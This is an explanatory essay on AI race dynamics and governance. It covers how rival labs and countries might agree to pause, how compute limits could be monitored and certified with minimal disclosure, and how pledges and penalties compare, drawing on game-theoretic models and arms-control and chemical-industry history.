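The delay before rivals learn of each other's progress may well grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Only 20 per cent expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models derived from it. A rival could then study every product on the market without learning how far ahead the company was. Participants also gave reasons to expect more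 openness, including commercial pressure, leaks and a habit of boasting.

Regulators may not see much more than rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a system a company relies on for daily work might escape regulation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses on models that perform privileged tasks inside a company, whether or not customers can also use them. It treats unreleased models as a related but separate problem, and warns that the capabilities of the most advanced ones may be especially hard to assess. A rival needs to know about those models to tell whether it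 is falling behind.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. How much the evaluator should tell rivals is a separate question.

### Who stops first?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms in that position.

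Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there can count on the other to see it and stop too.

Now suppose that the news takes a random amount of time to arrive. In the paper's main example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. Racing until then is worth 1.18 times a firm's current rate of profit, and an immediate joint stop is worth 10. The formulas give these values for firms that stop at different times:

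| Average delay before the news arrives | Value of stopping first | Value of racing on until the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **15** | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| **1** | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| **0.1** | 8.90 | 9.53 |

At an average delay of 15, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. If the news travels any more slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first. This limit is very forgiving, since at a delay of 15 the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of hearing about the stop before the disaster. Even that small chance is worth taking because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

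With faster news the firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, because the firm that keeps going improves its products while its rival stands still. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other gives in, and both run the risk in the meantime. Faster news shortens the contest by reducing the advantage of stopping second, which shrinks from 2.2 to 0.6 when the average delay falls from 1 to 0.1.

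An overseer could avoid the contest over who stops first by naming a date on which both firms must stop. Stopping together is worth more to a firm than stopping second, however long news takes to arrive, so two firms that trust each other to follow their interests should both comply. But a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. In the example with an average delay of 1, both firms race forever unless each sees at least about an 11 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Instant news lowers this threshold only to about 5 per cent, and faster news can sometimes do harm because a firm may be tempted to wait for proof before it stops.

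These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so high, and they are not estimates for AI. The result also holds only if stopping is safe. If existing systems remain dangerous, a high but constant risk gives a firm no reason to stop, since it would face the same risk after stopping.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

A delay in detecting a secret project may be harmless in the first month of a pause but too long a year later. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. Neither does any capability research, so the gap between their models stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and makes the same progress in less time.

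In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started cheating when the pause began. This is twice its original lag because it gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and has less left to copy as it closes the gap. The time the leader has to detect the cheating and respond is called the response window. It shrinks to 8.6 months if the cheating starts a year into the pause, and to 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

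As in the first section, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a mutual race 1.0 and racing alone 3.2. If the leader discovers the secret project in time, it restarts its own research and the cheater gets 1.0. If the chance of this is q, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a window half as long needs twice as much monitoring.

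Each country also has to be willing to pay for it. It gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will refuse any agreement under which its monitoring costs more than that. If η is the cost to each country of one unit of m, C the value of cooperating, R the value of a mutual race and T the value of cheating undetected, the agreement can last only while

(η/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≤ C − R

The left side is the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating, and the right side is what a country gains from the agreement. Gan sets η at 27, which makes the shortest workable window 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

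| Terms of the agreement | Shortest catch-up time it can tolerate | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Gan's main example** | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| **Leader needs two months to restart** | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| **Both do the same safety research** | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | 13.8 months | It can't begin |

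Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If officials need two months to act on a finding, the agreement ends eight months earlier.

Deterring a country from cheating also takes much less monitoring than stopping one that cheats. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times as much as the countries would pay for even at the start.

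The dates depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. If Gan uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, and the follower knows it. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts little more than a day. Planning around month 18.9 would therefore be a mistake, but the reason the window shrinks doesn't depend on these payoffs.

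### What carries over to companies?

The shrinking window applies to companies too, since a company that pauses its research still receives the chips it has ordered. But the leading American companies are closer together than Gan's two countries, so they have less time. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no need for the leader's ideas, would catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement could begin at half of Gan's main monitoring cost, but not at the full cost.

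If two rivals are level, a secret project puts the cheater ahead immediately, so whether an agreement can last depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement can hold at the main monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4. Having more than two companies probably makes matters worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which also models two countries, predicts that additional players would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases.

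Companies have a great advantage over countries in that a government can oversee them. An overseer with staff inside a company can read its training records, which should be faster and cheaper than spying on a foreign state. It can also fine a cheater, whereas in Gan's model the other side can only respond by racing again. If a cheater discovered in time also paid a fine worth 2 in Gan's units, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 17 per cent, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 to 3.3 months. An agreement could then begin even with the follower that catches up in 4.4 months.

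A fine can also work after a cheater has won a decisive lead, when restarting is useless. The overseer can still collect the money unless the lead has made the company too powerful to punish.

### Rivals beyond the overseer's reach

An American overseer has no such power over a company in China. Gan's scenario includes a foreign follower that races while the leading country restrains itself. If the leader pauses for the 12 months the follower needs to catch up and uses that time for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country falls from 80 to 29 per cent. But this assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI defensively. If the follower instead completes its project, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

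A foreign rival also changes which domestic speed limits look best. Even on the hopeful assumption, the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling on monthly risk raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. Making companies use older models for their research raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. That helps when there is no foreign rival, but here it gives the follower time to catch up, with equally dangerous systems and weaker safety research. A steady limit of 5 per cent of compute for capability research, with 25 per cent for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41 per cent. The common rule of 0.06 per cent, the best policy in Gan's model of competing companies, would let the foreign follower overtake after about 14 months.

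A longer pause would need a way to check on the other country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including some for finding covert projects. Large projects are the easiest to find. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which could show up in an analysis of the power grid. But a determined government might avoid detection this way by generating its own electricity, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

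Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that the search for hidden data centres becomes intractable as the size threshold for a violation falls, partly because the search relies on distinctive cooling equipment. It reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An intelligence service should do better, because Epoch concentrated on large, visible sites, but it would also be looking for sites that someone had tried to hide.

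A country could also split training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this would undermine inspections, but says that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still work. Whistleblowers may be the best hope for finding a small project, but no one can control when they come forward, and a truthful report in the ninth month would be too late if the response window is six months.

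### What if both sides expect a race?

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even with good monitoring, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* if firms can hide their progress even briefly. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the danger stays just as high and the other firm takes the lead. An inspector who truthfully reports that a rival is racing therefore gives a firm no reason to stop. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a more hopeful result, because fast enough news rules out an endless race in its main example. But in that example the danger is so great that a firm would rather stop than extend its lead over a rival that has stopped. A firm that thought the danger smaller would see its rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

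Monitoring makes restraint much less risky to try, though the objection is right that it can't guarantee restraint. In Gan's game, a country that pauses while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.6 if it doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does and restarts. With a 32 per cent chance of finding out in time, it should pause only if it is certain that its rival will pause too. With a 50 per cent chance, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do so. With a 90 per cent chance, that threshold falls to about 3 per cent, so a mutual race could persist only if each side were almost sure that the other would race.

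The two governments in Gan's model wouldn't pay for monitoring that good, because even a 50 per cent chance of timely discovery would cost each of them slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. But a company legally required to admit inspectors can't refuse because of the cost, so the relevant comparison is between that cost and the public benefit.

A penalty could remove the racing equilibrium. If monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a racing company in time, pausing while a rival races is worth 0.8 on average, and racing is worth 1.0. An expected penalty above 0.2 would therefore make pausing the better choice even for a company that expects its rival to race. Without monitoring, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.4. The overseer would have to exempt a company that restarts because its rival was found racing, or the penalty would punish the victim as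 well.

All of this requires the overseer to decide in advance what happens after it finds a violation, including who may restart training, how soon, and what penalty the offender faces. If the companies and their lawyers don't start arguing about these terms until the report arrives, the cheater can keep training in the meantime.

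## How little must an overseer disclose to reassure rivals?

An overseer with an employee's access to an AI company can see its models, its code and its plans. Rivals would like to see these too, both to check that the company is holding back and to compete with it. If the overseer passes on much of what it sees, companies will be reluctant to let it in. So it matters how little a rival needs to hear before it can safely hold back as well.

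Suppose a developer has promised to keep the computing power it uses for training below a stated limit until July. A rival might want to know the developer's intentions, such as whether its leaders would break the promise if nobody could catch them. It might also want to know the developer's capabilities, meaning what its best models can do, including unreleased ones, or its methods, such as code, training data and research ideas. Or it might ask only about compliance, meaning whether the developer stayed below the limit.

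### When a verdict is enough

A rival doesn't need to know a developer's intentions if the penalty for breaking the limit is large enough to deter even a developer that is tempted to race. Capabilities matter because a developer close to a decisive lead is harder to deter and so requires a larger penalty. But if the penalty would deter even the most capable developer the rival can plausibly imagine, the rival doesn't need to know how capable this one is. Knowing the developer's methods would help the rival copy it or guess how fast it is improving, but the methods have no bearing on whether the developer broke the limit.

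Information about compliance is harder to withhold, because the expected penalty depends on someone checking compliance. A rival that never hears from the overseer can't tell whether anyone has checked. A regular pass-or-fail verdict shows that someone has, and a fail warns the rival that it may need to respond. So if the penalty is large enough, the rival needs to know only the limit, the penalty and the verdict.

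A verdict can also help when a developer has doubts about the penalty. Suppose the developer will hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, but initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. Suppose also that an inspection catches 60 per cent of breaches and never fails a developer that complied. If the rival passes, the chance that it held back rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold. But the verdict covers only past conduct, so it reassures the developer only to the extent that the rival is likely to go on as before.

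This reasoning fails if the limit is vague. If a developer must have "adequate safeguards", a pass conveys little more than the inspector's opinion. Rivals will want to know the inspector's reasons, which may reveal the developer's methods. A precise limit can also fail to address the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between checking that a developer kept a model's training computation below a limit and showing that the limit addresses the danger. A developer with better algorithms could pass every inspection and still gain an advantage over its rivals.

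It also fails if the developer can race somewhere the inspector doesn't look. Under the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an overseer has to check what the developer declares, account for everything else its known data centres do, and look for hidden ones. A developer that cheats will choose the route the overseer is least likely to detect. If the overseer would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, and a pass should reassure rivals only as much as a check that catches 20 per cent of cheats.

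An overseer's verdict is useless if rivals think the overseer is biased or easily fooled. The best argument for disclosing more is that rivals don't have to trust an overseer as much if it publishes all its evidence.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Disclosing more can do harm even if no one steals anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the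 more capability matters relative to skimping on safety.

With n teams, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1, which is full safety. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The smaller its lead, the more safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

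For two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity (e = 1), μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **High enmity (e = 1), μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Lower enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own, but that hardly describes companies that constantly test their models, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. When enmity is at its highest, learning a rival's capability never makes the race safer. When enmity is lower, this knowledge makes the race safer if skill matters little and more dangerous if skill matters a lot.

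This is because when teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which remains fairly common.

In this model, the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race, each with a score, k, equal to its capability minus its safety. A state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

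e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, luck largely decides the outcome. When it is high, a small lead is almost enough to win.

Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6. At that value, a state evenly matched with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of full safety.

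Their historical examples show that both disclosure and secrecy can be dangerous. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957. The United States saw that it was close behind, hurried its own programme, failed in a test that December and reached orbit in January. Secrecy was no safer in the missile race of the same years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

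These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since each race had many other causes. But the missile race suggests how useful a limited disclosure can be. A believable certificate that the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 missiles would have corrected the American overestimate without revealing where the missiles were or how they worked.

The leading AI developers are only months apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. For both reasons, an overseer could make the race more dangerous by publishing a ranking of unreleased models. However, both papers assume that competitors can cut safety as much as they like. An enforced limit would leave a developer less room to cut safety if it learned that it was just behind. Publishing capabilities is therefore least harmful when the limit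 is strong, but that is also when rivals least need the information.

### Why governments turn inspectors away

Arms control is rare, even though rival states would usually both benefit from agreeing not to arm, and inspectors could check that they complied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is inspection itself, because the openness that proves compliance also exposes secrets.

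In one model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter secret arming, but better monitoring also reveals more that the monitoring state could use in an attack or an arms race. Beyond some point, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

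If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong argument for certificates that state only whether a developer complied. But the result assumes that monitoring uses almost no resources compared with arming. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the opposite simplification, counting the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. A real agreement would have to keep both the resources used and the secrets exposed at a level the developers could accept.

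The great powers limited large warships after the First World War because spies could easily see them under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Similarly, a developer may want to keep inspectors out because its lead is smaller than its investors think.

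Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Even so, it kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

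Coe and Vaynman examine arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But their explanation comes from a few settings, and earlier scholars thought domestic politics mattered more. It is hard to tell from these cases how often rivals would have reached an agreement if inspections had been safe.

AI companies have good reason to share Britain's and Iraq's worries. The data centre where an inspector would measure computing power also holds the models, the code and the training data. The secrets are, in Coe and Vaynman's term, "colocated" with the thing to be limited, which makes inspection riskier. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would give up the secrets. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would confine training to audited clusters and make the research transparent.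 Inspectors would then have fewer secrets to expose, but the leader would also lose much of its advantage, which may be more than it would give up for an agreement to hold back.

### Passing on a verdict without the evidence

The simplest method is a trusted inspector who sees everything and tells the rival only whether the developer complied. The developer still has to trust the inspector with everything else. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect such an inspector of covering up violations, or fear that its adversary's spies have infiltrated the inspection team.

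An instrument can do part of an inspector's job. In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that the wider inspection plan would miss some violations, but they judged it good enough. Inspectors also cost little compared with the weapons they help to avoid. An AI overseer could start with people and existing tools.

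Compute accounting checks whether a developer's declared activities add up to everything its chips did. For example, power meters might show that a developer's chips did about 100 units of work in a month, while the developer declares 60 for customers, 25 for safety research and 10 for capability research. The overseer would rerun samples of the declared jobs to check that they need as much computing as declared, then ask the developer about the missing 5 units. A successful check shows that the developer's known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work. The overseer learns how the developer divides its computing power, but rivals need to be told only that the totals add up.

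As of 2025, this was still a plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that power sensors could be fitted to existing data centres, but that the method has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis. Building these would be a large part of the cost. Small violations could also go undetected within the margin of error. For a company with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error equals 5,000 chips, enough for large-scale AI development by the paper's definition.

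A third approach runs the check inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how this could work for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. During training, the developer records hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data they came from. The secure hardware later loads one block of the run and confirms that the data match the hashes. It then repeats the calculations, compares the results and returns only a pass or a fail.

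*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies a similar idea to training that protects the privacy of the people in the data. The secure hardware repeats a small, random selection of the training steps and stops the run if it finds a discrepancy. At the end of the run, it certifies that every step it checked followed the declared procedure and that certain running totals, which could in principle include computing power, stayed within their limits. The certificate reveals little beyond the declared procedure.

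Checking a sample of training steps takes less computing than repeating them all. Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer has falsified 1 per cent of them. If the hardware repeats 300 steps chosen at random, it has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of missing every false one. It repeats only 0.03 per cent of the work, so even if it is 100 times slower than an ordinary AI chip, the check takes about 3 per cent as much chip time as the run. But if only ten steps are false, the same check has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching a large amount of hidden training than to proving that no step was falsified.

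Secure hardware could also let an overseer test a model without seeing inside it or showing the developer the test. Secrecy would make the test harder to game, but it might not make the result more meaningful. In a simulation by Dave, Truong and colleagues (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026), private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers present this as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies.

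The main weakness of secure hardware is that the developer usually owns the building that houses it. Cloud companies already sell hardware that lets customers verify that their data stayed sealed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this hardware still falls well short of withstanding a government with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing. Some current chips may need replacing, which would cost far more than the checks themselves.

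Cryptographic proofs are meant to let anyone confirm that a stated check took place without trusting whoever ran it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a malicious developer that controls its own training code, data and storage. Its method produces a public record of the training that outsiders can check with little effort and that leaks little private information. Outsiders must still trust a component that signs the record and that the developer can't forge or alter, but that component is much smaller than the whole training process.

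*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) goes further by removing the need for a trusted outside auditor. The public can verify that training followed a privacy rule while the data and the model stay confidential. But the method covers only a mathematically simple class of training problems, which doesn't include training large language models.

Cryptographers have more practical tools for checking what a finished model does. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to detect when a company answers a request with a model that behaves very differently from the one it claims to use. That could help a regulator confirm that a company had released the model it tested, but it wouldn't show how the company trained the model. The paper notes that training happens rarely, so verifiers could wait longer for a proof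 of training than for a proof of a single answer.

A mathematical proof can show that the training runs a developer declared obeyed the limit, but it can't show that the developer declared every run. Finding undeclared runs still takes compute accounting, inspectors or a whistleblower.

### One certificate, two developers

Suppose a rule limits each of two developers, A and B, to 100 units of training between January and June. A uses 90 units and B uses 20. At the end of July, the overseer announces only that both stayed within the limit.

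| | What A learns about B | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | B very probably kept to the limit | A very probably kept to the limit |
| **Training compute** | At most 100 units, or 11% more than A used | At most 100 units, or five times what B used |
| **Capabilities** | Little, since better methods could make up for less compute | Little, for the same reason |
| **Methods** | Nothing | Nothing |
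| **Intentions** | Little, since the penalty gave B a reason to comply | Little, for the same reason |

The same certificate is more reassuring to A, which now knows that B can't have used much more compute than A did. B knows only that A may have used up to five times as much as B. B might then ask the overseer whether A also stayed below 50 units. The overseer should refuse to answer, because each answer narrows the range of A's possible use. Ten well-chosen questions of this kind would reveal A's use to within about a tenth of a unit. The overseer should therefore certify compliance only with a limit that both developers accepted in advance.

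Rivals also learn something when a developer refuses inspection. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers in B's position, 100 have broken the limit. Half of these cheats refuse inspection, and so do 5 per cent of the honest developers, perhaps to protect their code. Of the 95 refusals, 50 come from cheats, so a refusal raises the chance that a developer broke the limit from 10 to 53 per cent. If the inspection catches 80 per cent of the cheats that accept it, 10 cheats and 855 honest developers pass, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent.

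A refusal from B should alarm A, but almost half of those who refuse in this example are innocent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a rule can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state which won't cooperate is cheating. Such a rule gives honest developers a reason to accept inspection, which makes the remaining refusals more suspicious. The rule is fair only if the inspection protects their secrets. Otherwise the overseer risks mistaking secrecy for cheating, as the United States did with Iraq.

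The timing of reports can also reveal information. If the overseer publishes passes promptly and takes longer only when it finds something odd, rivals will soon treat a late certificate as a probable fail. If it issues a certificate after each training run, the dates will show when each run finished. The overseer could avoid both problems by reporting on every developer on the same fixed day, with "not yet certified" as a possible result. But waiting for a fixed day delays news, which is dangerous if a rival has only a few months to respond to cheating.

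A fail reveals the most. If B fails, A learns that B broke the limit and may now have a stronger model than the limit was meant to allow. In the race models, news that a close rival has moved ahead can lead a developer to cut safety. Coe and Vaynman also mention a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of cheating weakens other parties' reasons to comply, or makes it harder to catch the next cheat. The overseer can reduce both dangers by keeping its detection methods secret, announcing with the fail that it has stopped B's training, and explaining what A may now do.

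## What do licences and legal penalties add to a voluntary pledge?

A developer that fails an inspection can carry on as before unless there is a penalty for failing. Developers could agree on a penalty among themselves, or a law could set one. A law can also require a licence, which lets an authority stop the work as well as fine the company afterwards. Heavier sanctions deter more, but they also do more harm if the authority misjudges the danger.

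### Punish every risk, or only broken pledges?

Han and colleagues model an AI race that includes bluffers. They use the model to compare penalising every developer that skips safety precautions with penalising only those that pledged to take precautions and then didn't.

The model pairs off developers from a population of 100. A careful developer needs about 100 rounds of work to reach the goal, while a careless one gets there sooner but risks losing everything in a disaster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and two that finish together share it. Developers tend to copy others that have done well rather than calculate their best strategy, so successful strategies spread. They also occasionally try something at random.

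The table shows a developer's average prize winnings if careless developers work one and a half times as fast as careful ones. The winnings are counted over the time one careful race takes and exclude the small costs and earnings along the way.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **60%** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
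| **90%** | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

In the model, when the risk is 60 per cent, a developer gains by being careless against a careful rival, but two careless developers do worse than two careful ones. A penalty for carelessness therefore helps them both. The penalty slows the careless developer down, and the heavier version cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer, so it can no longer win the race by being careless.

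The same penalty does harm when the risk is 20 per cent. Everyone takes precautions and earns 0.5, when they could all have skipped them and earned 0.6. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing carelessness only when the risk is high, but it may not learn how risky a new technology is until the technology is in wide use.

The proposed alternative is a pledge that developers are free to refuse. It takes effect only if both developers sign, and the penalty falls only on a developer that signs and then skips precautions. At intermediate risk, the signers that do best take precautions only when the other developer has also signed. At a 60 per cent risk, signing therefore leads to a race with precautions worth 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the race without precautions that follows a refusal. At 20 per cent, refusing is worth 0.6, so developers refuse.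 The regulator doesn't have to know the risk, because developers sign only when it is high enough to make precautions worthwhile.

A pledge still depends on the penalty for breaking it. If careful developers have to punish a bluffer themselves, and doing so slows both equally, some bluffers survive. An outside institution can punish the bluffer without slowing the honest developers. If the penalty cuts a bluffer's speed by only 0.5, it prevents less of the careless work at intermediate risk than a larger cut would.

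This is a good argument for penalising broken pledges, but a weaker one for letting dangerous developers refuse to pledge. The model includes only the developers' winnings. At a 20 per cent risk, two careless developers together win 0.2 of a prize more than two careful ones, but because they finish more races, they cause 0.3 disasters in the same time. If each disaster did outsiders harm worth more than about two-thirds of a prize, the harm would outweigh the gain. The model also assumes that the institution catches every bluffer.

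*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaces the copying rule with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which play developers, regulators and users, each with its own payoffs. In these simulations, when users trusted developers and regulators only on certain conditions, this seemed to encourage both to behave badly, and users mostly ended up trusting neither. Both behaved better when users trusted them fully. This is weak evidence about people or companies, because the models had no money at stake and may have been repeating claims about regulation from their training data.

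### Chemical companies that checked themselves

American chemical companies spent more than a decade under a pledge that carried almost no penalty for breaking it. In 1984, an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

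Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled no one when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). This was partly because competition law limits how far an association of competitors can punish its members.

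King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in their industry. After joining, they reduced their emissions relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cleaned up faster after 1990, but the members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox conclude that some companies used membership to hide their lack of effort, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from the companies that were trying.

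Members' slower progress may have other explanations. They may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, or already made the cheap improvements. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the slower progress was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The programme probably didn't speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions, but it's less certain whether it slowed them down.

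An industry spokesman replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He also pointed out that a world summit had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, though this is not evidence that it reduced emissions.

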